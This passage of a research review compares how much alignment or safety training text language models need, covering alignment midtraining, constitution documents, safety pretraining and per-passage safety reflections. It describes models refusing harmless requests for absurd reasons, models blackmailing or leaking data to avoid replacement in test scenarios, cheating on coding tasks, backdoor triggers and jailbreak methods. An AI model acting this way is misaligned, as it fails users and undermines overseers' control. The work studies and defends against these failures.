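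Compassion faded quickly, while the effect of the alignment documents lasted through 4 billion tokens of post-training, and the reason for this difference is unclear. The ratio of later training to documents can't fully explain it. Five thousand ordinary instruction examples almost certainly contain fewer tokens than the animal documents did, while post-training in the other study used eight times as many tokens as the late dose. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point to the order of training, since they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs to a base model. The absolute size of the dose may also matter. Giving the same base model 5 million, 50 million and 500 million tokens of one kind of document, followed by identical post-training, would help distinguish these explanations.

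## Alignment documents in larger models and after reinforcement learning

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tried to extend Tice and colleagues' result to conditions closer to commercial training, including reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave about 340 million tokens of the same documents to a model the size of o4-mini, one of its small reasoning models, and then trained it to reason. The documents still affected the model's answers to questions that closely resembled the documents. In more realistic tests, documents about aligned AI did no better overall than documents about misaligned AI.

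Two months later, researchers at Anthropic reported that other documents had greatly reduced misbehaviour in AI agents, in one case with only 41 million tokens. The amount of text alone cannot explain the difference between the two results, because the company that used more text saw the smaller effect. The two companies also used different documents, tests and later training.

### Three runs at OpenAI

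OpenAI began with a model that had finished ordinary pretraining. It trained the model on 230,000 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action in one run, and on the same number in which the AI takes the misaligned action in another. It mixed no other text with the documents. A baseline run omitted this stage.

All three models then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on maths, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The finished models scored about the same as one another on a science benchmark and a programming benchmark.

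On Tice and colleagues' two-choice questions, the models came out in the expected order, with the baseline in the middle. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller again on the questions without matching documents. All three models also chose the aligned action much more often than Tice and colleagues' models had, so the documents had less room to help. (The post's introduction claims that the effects of the misaligned documents tend to disappear after reasoning post-training. That is hard to square with the clear differences in its results.)

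OpenAI also ran seven chat tests, including tests of compliance with the company's published rules for its models, deception in real ChatGPT conversations, and willingness to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. On every test, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents both behaved at least as well as the baseline. The two models differed from each other on only two tests. The one trained on aligned documents did better in the blackmail scenario, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being.

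The agentic tests covered secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems. The model trained on aligned documents scored best on a test of falsifying logs and a test of colluding with other agents, but worst on a test that involved verifying a long document. The three models' average scores across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

### Whether 340 million tokens were too few

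OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may not have been enough. That is a fairly large dose in absolute terms, about 800 times the text in the 250 documents of the gibberish backdoor and two thirds of what Tice and colleagues added after midtraining. But it could be a tiny share of the training data. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the pretraining corpus, but if it was as large as Olmo 3 7B's, the documents made up less than 0.006% of the text, compared with 0.09% in Tice and colleagues' late version.

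Constant share would then predict a much weaker effect at OpenAI, while constant count would predict an effect of similar size. The smaller gaps on the two-choice questions fit constant share slightly better, but they could also be due to the high scores of all three models or to the reinforcement learning.

The chat tests make a shortage of text a less convincing explanation. Too small a dose should leave a model close to the baseline, yet the documents substantially improved scores in the blackmail scenario and on the well-being benchmark, so there was evidently enough text to change behaviour in unfamiliar contexts. The difference between good and bad examples did not carry over, and it isn't obvious that more of the same text would have fixed that, though with only one dose tested, it remains possible.

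OpenAI also suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to the model, which then learns good behaviour more efficiently during reinforcement learning. This explanation fits the chat results better, since scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as reinforcement learning went on. Alternatively, the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests, in which case higher scores would not mean better behaviour. The substantial gains came on two artificial tests and not on the one that used real conversations, but this is weak evidence for either explanation.

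If OpenAI had compared aligned documents only with no documents, the chat results would have looked like a modest success. Most experiments on alignment documents make only that comparison, so part of the benefit they report could come from the documents making their topic salient rather than from the good examples in them.

OpenAI's remaining suggestions are to add the documents earlier, during pretraining, or to use a different kind of text, such as material that teaches a model its developer's rules and how to reason about them. Anthropic's researchers had been working on the second idea.

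### Documents that explain a specification

A model specification is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Developers usually teach it by fine-tuning the model on example conversations, but the same examples can be consistent with several values. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a stage before fine-tuning, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the specification and the reasons for it.

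They first tried this with two specifications that prescribed the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One justified the preferences by affordability and the other by loyalty to America. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The affordability model then preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the other model took more pro-American positions on politics.

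Both models had trained on the same kind of document, so salience alone can't explain why they diverged. The content of the documents determined what the models learned from the cheese examples. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations generalised less well.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on agentic misalignment, a set of scenarios in which a model works as a company's email agent and learns that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations without tools.

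Documents and fine-tuning together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on examples that included the model's reasoning, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. Documents alone were also much less effective than the combination. The test scenarios had a new format, long tasks with tools, but the specification covered exactly the motives they were designed to provoke. A developer who wrote about some other danger might see a smaller improvement on these tests.

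In their experiment on scale, the researchers held the amount of document text constant at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The documents helped at every size. To match the results of documents and fine-tuning together, fine-tuning alone needed about 40 times as much fine-tuning data in Qwen2.5-32B. In Qwen3-32B, it needed about 60 times as much when the examples had no reasoning and 10 times as much when they did.

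Documents and fine-tuning examples can therefore partly replace each other, which makes it difficult to define a minimum dose for either. With the largest sets of reasoning examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions were close to zero misalignment, so the test may have become too easy to show a difference. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method might add little when a developer uses a lot of computing power on reasoning post-training. OpenAI's experiment included that kind of training, whereas Li and colleagues report no reinforcement learning.

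### How much constitution text Anthropic used

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes how Anthropic used documents about Claude's constitution, the company's specification for Claude, to reduce agentic misalignment. The researchers think Claude's earlier safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, left it unprepared for work with tools, so it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI systems in dramatic situations. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

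If that diagnosis is right, better stories about AI should help. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that behave as the constitution describes, then fine-tuned it on general chat data. This significantly reduced misbehaviour in their test scenarios, although the stories were not about blackmail or anything similar. In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to a set of documents about the constitution reduced rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

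Their comparison of doses is more informative than anything OpenAI or Li and colleagues report. They trained models on increasing amounts of constitution text and gave them all the same fine-tuning. The blackmail rate kept falling as the amount of text increased to 350 million tokens, the most they tried. A varied set of over 300 million tokens cut the rate from more than 60% to 25%, and a large set with more emphasis on positive stories cut it from 65% to 19%.

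The effect seems to grow gradually with the amount of data, rather than appearing at a threshold as the gibberish backdoor did. After training on several hundred million tokens of constitution text, a model still resorted to blackmail in about a fifth to a quarter of tests. The smaller sets were not random samples of the larger ones, so they differed slightly in content as well as size, though Kutasov and colleagues doubt that this made a noticeable difference. The comparison also doesn't vary the amount of other text, so it can't show whether the effect depends on a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data.

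Much smaller sets of conversations had a larger effect. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, which already had safety training, on about 30 million tokens of examples in which an AI resists temptations much like those in the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they trained instead on examples from the same writing model after prompting it to reason about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens.

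They reached the same level with just 3 million tokens of a different kind of conversation, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. That is only about seven times the text in the gibberish backdoor. The quality of the advice was crucial. An earlier version of the set, which lacked a final step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, nearly failed, leaving the rate at 19%, although it presumably had about the same number of conversations.

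### What the reinforcement learning rewarded

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the effect of the documents lasts by putting four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning. One version had only general fine-tuning beforehand, and the other three had trained on constitution documents and then on different sets of conversations. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that the versions that started out more aligned remained more aligned throughout, both in avoiding misbehaviour and in showing actively admirable behaviour.

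The two studies used very different reinforcement learning, which may explain why this result seems to contradict OpenAI's. Anthropic used training tasks that reward harmless behaviour, so later training pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's tasks rewarded correct answers and were not meant to teach safety. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their documents would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

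In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a short constitution through documents, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The constitution's rules included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation, along with easily measured preferences for certain cheeses and for America. The researchers then used further reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking one of the rules.

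In one experiment, researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests that were disguised in a particular way. A model trained without the constitution gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of these requests at the start and 82% after 60 training steps. A model trained with it was at 60% after 60 steps, but the two were about the same after 120. Even when the researchers kept rewarding obedience to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the model gave harmful answers to 65% of the disguised requests. A model trained on a constitution with no rule against harm learned to give harmful answers about as slowly, so that rule didn't cause the delay.

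The other experiment rewarded cheating on coding tasks, and the model learned this despite the constitution too. The constitution's effects lasted better on behaviour less related to the reward. After learning to cheat at coding, the model still cheated about half as often as the original on simple writing tasks. After learning to answer the disguised requests, it lied barely more than before, whereas lying increased in the model without the constitution. However, the preference for America often faded even when the later reward was unrelated to it.

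Khursheed and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found lasting effects because the later training did not reward the opposite behaviour. That could explain Anthropic's result, but it doesn't fully explain OpenAI's, where no reward was designed to encourage misbehaviour. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* offers a possible link. It found that documents had less influence when reinforcement learning replaced supervised fine-tuning, even on tasks that favoured neither of two competing motives.

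A large dose of alignment documents does not guarantee that a model will stay aligned once it has learned to cheat. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, which presented cheating during training as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tasks. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned, but it became misaligned anyway.

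### Fictional scenarios and explained principles

OpenAI's documents, which failed, were fiction, but they also gave the AI's reasons for its choice. Anthropic's documents, which worked, explained principles but also included a great deal of fiction, which improved results both alone and in combination with other documents. The difference between fiction and explained principles therefore doesn't neatly account for the different results. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories mattered, and allow that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

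Comparisons within a single study are more useful. Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five core rules and used equal amounts of training text for each. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many detailed rules. Both additions reduced misalignment, but explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting a rule to excuse harmful behaviour. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with detailed rules. Explanations therefore helped, but some of the benefit came from giving the model more guidance of any kind.

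Khursheed and colleagues found no such advantage. They compared three constitutions. One gave no reasons, another told the model to obey because the constitution said so, and the third derived every other rule from loyalty to America. After the opposing reinforcement learning, the models were about equally harmful and made similar excuses. But the third constitution gave a strange reason to avoid harm, that America's lead in AI depends on trust, and loyalty to America was the preference that later training tended to erode. A more persuasive explanation might have lasted better. They also trained only one model on each constitution, so they could easily have missed a small difference.

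How a developer writes the documents can matter as much as their general type. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a trial of similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash. The team got no positive result from documents for many weeks, and some versions severely damaged the model's abilities. Documents eventually helped on most of four unfamiliar safety tests, often adding to the benefit of fine-tuning, which helped on all four.

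The team credits several changes, including planning which trait each document would show and why, rewriting drafts thoroughly, and removing stock plots in which a critic comes to see that Gemini was right. It did not test these changes separately. It also found that early models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably act on them. A developer who judged whether the dose was enough by asking a model about its principles would therefore have stopped too soon.

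The table sets out the main differences between the three experiments that bear most directly on dose.

| | OpenAI | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the documents | AI systems choosing between two actions | A specification and the reasons for it | Claude's constitution, plus stories |
| Amount of text | About 340 million tokens | 41 million tokens | 14 million to 350 million tokens |
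| Fine-tuning on the same values | None | Yes | In some versions |
| Later reinforcement learning | Maths, coding and reasoning | None reported | Harmlessness tasks, in one experiment |
| Comparison with documents that teach bad behaviour | Yes | No | No |

The OpenAI and Anthropic work differs in almost everything besides the kind of document, so comparing the two can't show that explained principles are better than scenarios, or how much text either kind needs. Geodesic Research, the organisation behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now says that the method is not a complete answer to commercial post-training. It also points out that *Teaching Claude Why* doesn't test hostile reinforcement learning or give enough detail for others to repeat the work.

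The results do agree on one test, blackmail. OpenAI's version lightly adapts a scenario from the agentic misalignment tests that Anthropic's researchers used, and training on aligned documents gave better results on it than either training on misaligned documents or the baseline. The clearest failures in OpenAI's tests came on scheming and impossible coding problems, for which neither Li and colleagues nor Kutasov and colleagues report a comparable test. Anthropic's documents might have done no better on those.

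## Safety text spread through the whole of pretraining

Other researchers rewrite harmful passages in the corpus or attach safety labels to its text, usually from the start of pretraining, instead of adding alignment documents to an otherwise ordinary corpus. This takes far more data. One project rewrote about 100 billion tokens, which is 18 times the largest dose of alignment documents and roughly 240,000 times the dose for the gibberish backdoor.

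Doses of this size are not evidence that a safety disposition requires a constant share of the corpus. A developer who rewrites every harmful passage will rewrite ten times as much text in a corpus ten times as large, whether or not the disposition requires that much. These studies are more useful for measuring how much safe behaviour survives later training when safety text is plentiful.

### Scoring text by human preference

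The idea is older than the 250-document result. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways to pretrain a model to produce less content that people object to, such as offensive comments, personal information and poor code. The best was conditional training, which adds no documents. A separate model scores the training text by human preference, and the language model learns to predict text given its score. A developer can later ask for text with a good score.

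Pretraining on scored text satisfied human preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, which Korbak and colleagues describe as learning undesirable behaviour and then unlearning it. The models maintained their performance on other tasks, but they had only about 100 million parameters. Because the method scores the whole corpus, the results also don't show how much scored text would have been enough.

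### Rewriting the harmful part of the web

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, worked with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and used the scores to make four changes:

- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote passages with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations between a parent and child. These kept the facts but explained why the subject was sensitive. This is the 100 billion tokens.
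- Passages with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why.
- A further set of documents turned those dialogues into articles on the ethical principle involved, written like pages from an educational website.
- In unsafe passages, the researchers inserted a special marker at random positions, amounting to 5% of the passage's length. Safe text never contained it.

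The page for the released model, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, lists a training budget of 600 billion tokens. If the model saw each rewritten token once, rewritten text made up about a sixth of its pretraining.

After instruction tuning that included refusals, the models all complied with almost none of the harmful requests in four standard benchmarks. A few hundred refusals can be enough to produce this result for direct requests, so the researchers then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of benign school maths problems, and repeated the test. In the table, the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests the model complied with. Each of the last three rows adds a kind of text to the row above.

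| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus articles on ethics | 20.0% |

The three additions roughly halved the rate. The ethics articles produced the smallest of the three gains, 5.1 points by Maini and colleagues' own figures, although the paper credits them with the largest. They were added last, when fewer failures remained to be fixed. Each step added both a new kind of text and more text, so it is impossible to tell whether simply adding more refusal dialogues would have worked just as well.

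A rate of 20% is still high for a model with this much safety text in its pretraining, given that the later training was ordinary school maths. The full method reached 8.4% by also using the marker to steer generation. Its search procedure, SafeBeam, keeps several candidate continuations at each step and estimates how likely the marker is to follow each one. It discards the half where the marker is most likely, then keeps the most fluent of the rest.

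The marker is a little like a backdoor's trigger, because it is a string that appears only with one kind of text. Teaching it only during instruction tuning worked much less well, with a rate of about 30% after the maths problems. That comparison varies both the training stage and the amount of marked text, so either could explain the weaker result.

### Why removing harmful text can backfire

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly less safe than training on everything. The 5-point difference between the two models could be chance, but *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also found that safe text alone produced the least safe of its base models.

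One explanation is that a model has to recognise harmful text to avoid it. Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues argued in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that some toxic text in pretraining can make later correction easier. Sam and colleagues cite their work for the claim that a model trained on filtered data may understand harmful content poorly and so comply with harmful requests more readily. If that is right, some of the harmful text in a corpus gives the model a contrast that later training relies on, even though harmful text also dilutes the safety text. Clean examples of the same task similarly strengthened the backdoors that Clarke and colleagues studied.

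Filtering can also fail because a model can work out harmful facts from harmless ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) showed this with about 2.5 billion tokens of invented medical facts and a model of 135 million parameters. A statement that a particular drug causes heart failure counted as harmless, because a patient might need to know it. Only the reverse, naming a drug that would cause heart failure, counted as harmful.

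Researchers removed every harmful statement from the pretraining text and trained the model to refuse harmful questions. The model still named a correct drug in 30.6% of cases when an attacker supplied the first word of its answer, and in 43.2% after fine-tuning on harmless data. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

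Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings worked worse than deleting them, with rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. *Safety Pretraining* found the opposite, probably because its test measures something different. In the invented world, an attack succeeds only if the model names a correct drug, so any text that preserves the fact helps the attacker. The test in *Safety Pretraining* measures willingness to comply, which a rewritten passage can reduce without removing the knowledge.

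### When the safety text should start

Sam and colleagues pretrained 1.7B models on 600 billion tokens each and varied when they introduced the datasets from *Safety Pretraining*. They added the datasets at the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout. The table shows which starting point produced the safest model.

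| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | after 20% or 60% | at the beginning |
| After instruction tuning | after 20% or 60% | at the beginning |
| After fine-tuning on maths | after about 20% | at the beginning |
| Jailbreaks optimised against the model | little difference | after 20% or 60% |

The best time to start depends on how the model generates text. Ordinary sampling picks from the most likely next tokens, so safety depends on what the model tends to write. SafeBeam also uses the model's estimate of how likely the marker is to come next, so that estimate has to be accurate. Sam and colleagues suggest that training on marked text for longer makes it more accurate.

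Their analysis of the models' internal activity supports this. They trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe passages using only the activity in the model's last layer. It worked best when the safety text had been in the training data from the beginning, especially if that text included markers. Ordinary sampling doesn't use the marker, so a model can distinguish the two kinds of text well and still write unsafe text.

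Why ordinary sampling should favour a delay is less clear. Sam and colleagues suggest that very early safety text may interfere with learning basic language and leave the model with shallow rules of thumb. Their capability tests offer little support for this, since the model given safety text from the beginning had the highest average score, 37.2%, compared with 35.6% to 36.7% for the others. The jailbreak result also fits poorly with the simple account of SafeBeam, because a delay helped in that test.

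For ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues' overall recommendation is to start adding safety text between 20% and 60% of the way through pretraining. The evidence for waiting as long as 60% is weakest after fine-tuning on maths, which is the only test of whether the safety behaviour survives further training. They describe their chart of the fine-tuned models as favouring a start at the beginning or after 20%. Their error bands also appear to measure variation across repeated samples from each model, not across repeated pretraining runs, so another set of runs might rank the starting points differently.

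Sam and colleagues acknowledge that a model that starts later also sees less safety text. If the mixture stayed constant once the safety text began, the model that started after 60% of pretraining saw 40% as much of it as a model that had it from the start. They argue that timing must matter apart from quantity, because more safety text did not consistently produce a safer model.

The result may also be evidence about dose. Under ordinary sampling, the base models trained on less safety text were safer than the one trained on all of it, so much of the full dose was probably unnecessary for that test. Tice and colleagues' small late dose also did about as well as a much larger one, but it had the advantage of coming last. In this study, every model given safety text kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, so a late start did not make the text more recent.

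### SafeLM's refusals of harmless requests

SafeLM may have learned to refuse too much. When Li, Tang and colleagues asked it for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style, it declined, partly on the grounds that this was not a culturally appropriate way to plan a trip. It also refused to write an advertisement for a more comfortable nappy, citing the need for care with children's products.

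SafeLM gave helpful answers to 89% of 300 ordinary instructions, compared with 94% for Li, Tang and colleagues' standard model. On a test of following precise instructions, SafeLM scored 13% and the standard model scored 27%. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute both gaps to over-refusal. Maini and colleagues had found no such gap on 300 harmless requests about controversial subjects.

The two models had different post-training data, which could explain much of the gap on precise instructions in particular. On another measure, a judge preferred SafeLM's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 38% of the time, compared with 23% for the standard model. Sam and colleagues' comparison is fairer because all their models had the same post-training. With ordinary sampling, starting the safety text early slightly *increased* compliance with harmless requests. SafeLM does refuse some harmless requests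 for absurd reasons, but its pretraining text may not be the cause.

### A safety judgement after every passage

Li, Tang and colleagues instead leave the pretraining text as it is and insert a short "safety reflection" after every segment of around a hundred words. The reflection contains the word "Safe", or "Unsafe" followed by a category such as violence. A small classifier produces these labels. After the reflection on an unsafe segment, they also insert an end-of-text token to teach the model to stop writing there, although the rest of the document still follows in the training data.

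The main models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. That much text would contain several hundred million reflections, each only a few tokens long. Almost all of this corpus is harmless, so most reflections presumably just confirm that a passage is safe.

In the first test, base models had to continue a harmful text from its opening. Reflections reduced the attack success rate from 9.89% to 2.92%. A second version, which added a short hint about what the next segment would cover, reduced it to 1.01%. These figures are not comparable with those in *Safety Pretraining* because the starting points were very different. On the same kind of test, its standard base model had a rate of 44% and its safety-pretrained model 11%.

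The improvement disappeared after ordinary post-training. Li, Tang and colleagues trained four versions, with reflections in pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, both or neither. They then tried two attacks. In one, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. In the other, an algorithm searches for text that makes the model comply when added to a request. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which another model judged the answer to be unsafe compliance.

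| Reflections in pretraining | Reflections in fine-tuning | Attacker writes the opening | Attacker adds an optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64% | 36% |
| Yes | No | 65% | 60% |
| No | Yes | 18% | 7% |
| Yes | Yes | 7% | 2% |

Several hundred million reflections in pretraining gave no protection unless fine-tuning also included reflections. Including them only in fine-tuning removed most of the danger, and adding them to pretraining as well more than halved the remainder. A developer who tested only the base model would have concluded that the pretraining dose was enough.

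The method's resistance to further fine-tuning also depends on help from the developer. Li, Tang and colleagues assume that a company lets customers fine-tune its model but controls the process. The company mixes about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and starts every answer with the marker that opens a reflection. With both measures, the model complied with no harmful requests after fine-tuning on school maths and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers, compared with 20.75% and 79.5% without them. The second version, with hints, did no better, complying with 33.5% after fine-tuning on the maths problems alone.

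This looks like the loss of a habit rather than a change of values. The customer's examples contain no reflections, so the model stops producing them and loses the step in which it judged its own answer. Because the habit should appear in every answer, every ordinary example without a reflection trains the model against it.

### Whether any of these studies varied the dose alone

None of the three studies of 1.7B models varied the amount of safety text while holding everything else constant. Two experiments come close.

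Maini and colleagues inserted their marker at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions in unsafe passages, leaving the rest of the data unchanged. The 5% rate worked best. The comparison isolates the density of markers within a passage, but it provides little evidence about how many marked passages a model needs, because that number stayed the same.

Li, Tang and colleagues varied the spacing of reflections in a smaller model, which had 360 million parameters and was pretrained on 25 billion tokens. The table shows unsafe compliance under the same two attacks.

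| Maximum words between reflections | Attacker writes the opening | Attacker adds an optimised string |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 1% |
| 200 | 27% | 22% |
| 300 | 39% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 24% |

The closest spacing clearly worked best, but the trend reversed beyond 300 words. On a second set of harmful requests, the optimised strings succeeded 4% of the time at a spacing of 100 words, 30% at 200 and 6% at 1,000. This pattern is hard to reconcile with any simple relation between dose and safety, and may reflect chance differences between models.

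The spacing also changed in the fine-tuning data, so a model trained on closer reflections presumably checks its own answers more often. An answer shorter than 1,000 words might contain no check after the one at its beginning. Close spacing could therefore help because the model checks more often when in use, even if it would have learned to judge safety just as well from a tenth as many reflections.

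Reflections helped at all four model sizes that Li, Tang and colleagues tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But as size increased, models that saw reflections only in fine-tuning quickly got better at classifying text as safe or unsafe, which narrowed the advantage of adding reflections in pretraining. The researchers suggest that larger models might keep much of the benefit with reflections in only the later part of the corpus, which would reduce processing, but they have not tested this.

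## Why the two kinds of dose can follow different rules

The doses in these experiments range from about 300 examples to 100 billion tokens, and the size of a dose poorly predicts how broadly it changes a model. The table compares the main cases. Each share refers to the stage of training in which the researchers added the data.

| Study and behaviour | Dose | Share | Model size | Test | After later training |
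|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues: gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents (420,000 tokens) | 0.00016–0.0035% | 0.6–13B | Rise in perplexity | No realistic post-training |
| Hu and colleagues: one harmful command after a trigger | About 500,000 documents (100 million tokens) | 0.1% | 4B | Any success in 32 tries | 92.7% (common trigger), 10.5% (rare trigger) |
| Bianchi and colleagues: refusing harmful requests | 500–1,000 examples | 2.4–4.8% | 7B and 13B | Harmfulness of replies | Not tested |
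| Paulo and colleagues: broad misalignment | About 295 examples | 100% | 7B | 44 open questions | In GPT-4o, about 200 harmless examples removed a similar effect |
| Tice and colleagues: choosing the aligned action | 5.5 billion tokens throughout training | About 1% | 6.9B | Two-choice questions | 13% misaligned, against 35% without the documents |
| Tice and colleagues: the same | 500 million tokens after midtraining | 50% | 6.9B | The same | 15%, against 35% |
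| OpenAI: acting as an aligned AI | About 340 million tokens | 100% | Similar to o4-mini | Chat and agentic tests | No overall advantage over documents about misaligned AI |
| *Safety Pretraining*: refusing harmful requests | About 100 billion rewritten tokens, plus dialogues and articles | About a sixth | 1.7B | Compliance with harmful requests | 20% complied after maths training, against 39% |

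### A simple counting model

A toy model shows how a backdoor's dose could stay constant while a disposition's dose grows with the corpus. It is only an illustration, and none of these studies proposes it. Suppose that a language model chooses between responses according to how much training text supports each one in the same context. Let *n* be the number of tokens that support the behaviour and *m* the number of contrary tokens. Let *k* be the prior weight on other responses, also measured in tokens. (This is not the *k* in the earlier power law.) Then

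probability of the behaviour = *n* / (*n* + *m* + *k*)

For a rare trigger, *m* is close to zero, so a probability of 90% requires *n* = 9*k*, regardless of corpus size. If Souly and colleagues' 420,000 poisoned tokens were just enough for 90%, *k* would be about 47,000 tokens, whether the corpus had 12 billion or 260 billion tokens.

Now suppose a behaviour should appear in an everyday context and contrary text makes up 0.01% of the corpus. A corpus of 12 billion tokens then contains 1.2 million contrary tokens. Ignoring *k*, the developer needs nine times as many supporting tokens, or 10.8 million, for a 90% probability of the behaviour. With a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the developer needs 234 million. Both doses are 0.09% of the corpus. If the developer kept the dose at 234 million tokens while the corpus grew to 2.6 trillion, the probability would fall to 47%.

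Both hypotheses about scale therefore follow from one rule. If contrary text makes up a share *c* of a corpus of *T* tokens, the dose for 90% is

*n* = 9 × (*k* + *cT*)

The dose looks constant when *cT* is much smaller than *k*, and looks like a constant share of the corpus when *cT* is much larger. If *k* is 47,000 and *c* is 0.01%, the two terms are equal at 470 million tokens, far below the size of a modern corpus.

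In this model, a disposition would have a constant dose if pretraining text contained almost nothing relevant in its context, but a backdoor with a very common trigger would not. It makes no difference whether the behaviour is good or bad, or whether it is called a backdoor.

### Where counting fits the results and where it fails

The model fits the constant dose of the gibberish backdoor, but not how the backdoor developed. Under this model, if 250 documents gave a probability of 90%, then 100 documents should have given 78%, enough to make the backdoor obvious. But the attack failed with 100 documents at every model size.

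The formula also doesn't include the size of the model. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the same dose of poison made the common trigger work on 0.7% of tries in the smallest model (0.6B) and 50.9% in the largest (4B). For the formula to reproduce this, *m* + *k* would have to be about 150 times larger for the smallest model than for the largest.

The order of training causes larger errors. In Tice and colleagues' base models, 5.5 billion tokens of alignment documents spread throughout training left a misalignment rate of 9.2%, while 500 million tokens at the end left 0.9%. The formula gives an *m* + *k* of about 560 million tokens for the first result and about 4.5 million for the second, although the rest of the training text was almost identical. An experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* is a more extreme case. After midtraining on 190 million tokens of alignment text,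 a model with about 110 billion parameters followed a charter of rules in 90% of the choices where the charter conflicted with maximising profit. After training on 164 examples that went against the charter, it did so in only 13%. Those examples contained at most about 80,000 tokens, so each token would have to count for at least 16,000 of the earlier midtraining tokens to explain the examples' effect.

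Giving late text more weight would not repair the formula where additional text has the opposite effect to the one expected. Tice and colleagues found, for example, that after post-training, the model that had seen 5.5 billion tokens about *misaligned* AI chose the misaligned action 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding 500 million tokens of the same documents late in training raised the rate to about 45%. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The counting model does not allow for this, because in it contrary text can only do harm. Sam and colleagues' models were also often safer when the safety text began later, which meant that they saw less of it.

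The formula also assumes that training a model in one context doesn't change its behaviour in another. If so, clean preference data, which contains no trigger, should add nothing to *m* in the triggered context and leave a backdoor intact. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a separate model scored the harmfulness of answers with and without the trigger. But after clean preference optimisation, the two sets of scores overlapped even at the highest dose of fine-tuning poison tested.

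The effect of small refusal sets is just as hard to explain by counting examples. Bianchi and colleagues' model without safety data gave safe replies to 6 of 50 malicious instructions, or 12%. If that were the share of safe replies in all the relevant text the model had ever seen, raising it to 90% would take nearly eight times as much new text, all of it safe replies. A few hundred refusals cannot plausibly amount to this. They can work if fine-tuning selects a behaviour the model already learned in pretraining, but then the effect of each example depends on which behaviours the model learned there.

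The counting model is therefore useful mainly for its predictions about contrary text. It gives a reason to expect that the dose needed to instill a disposition could grow with the corpus, but its numbers are not estimates of how much safety text a developer needs.

### The assistant format as a trigger

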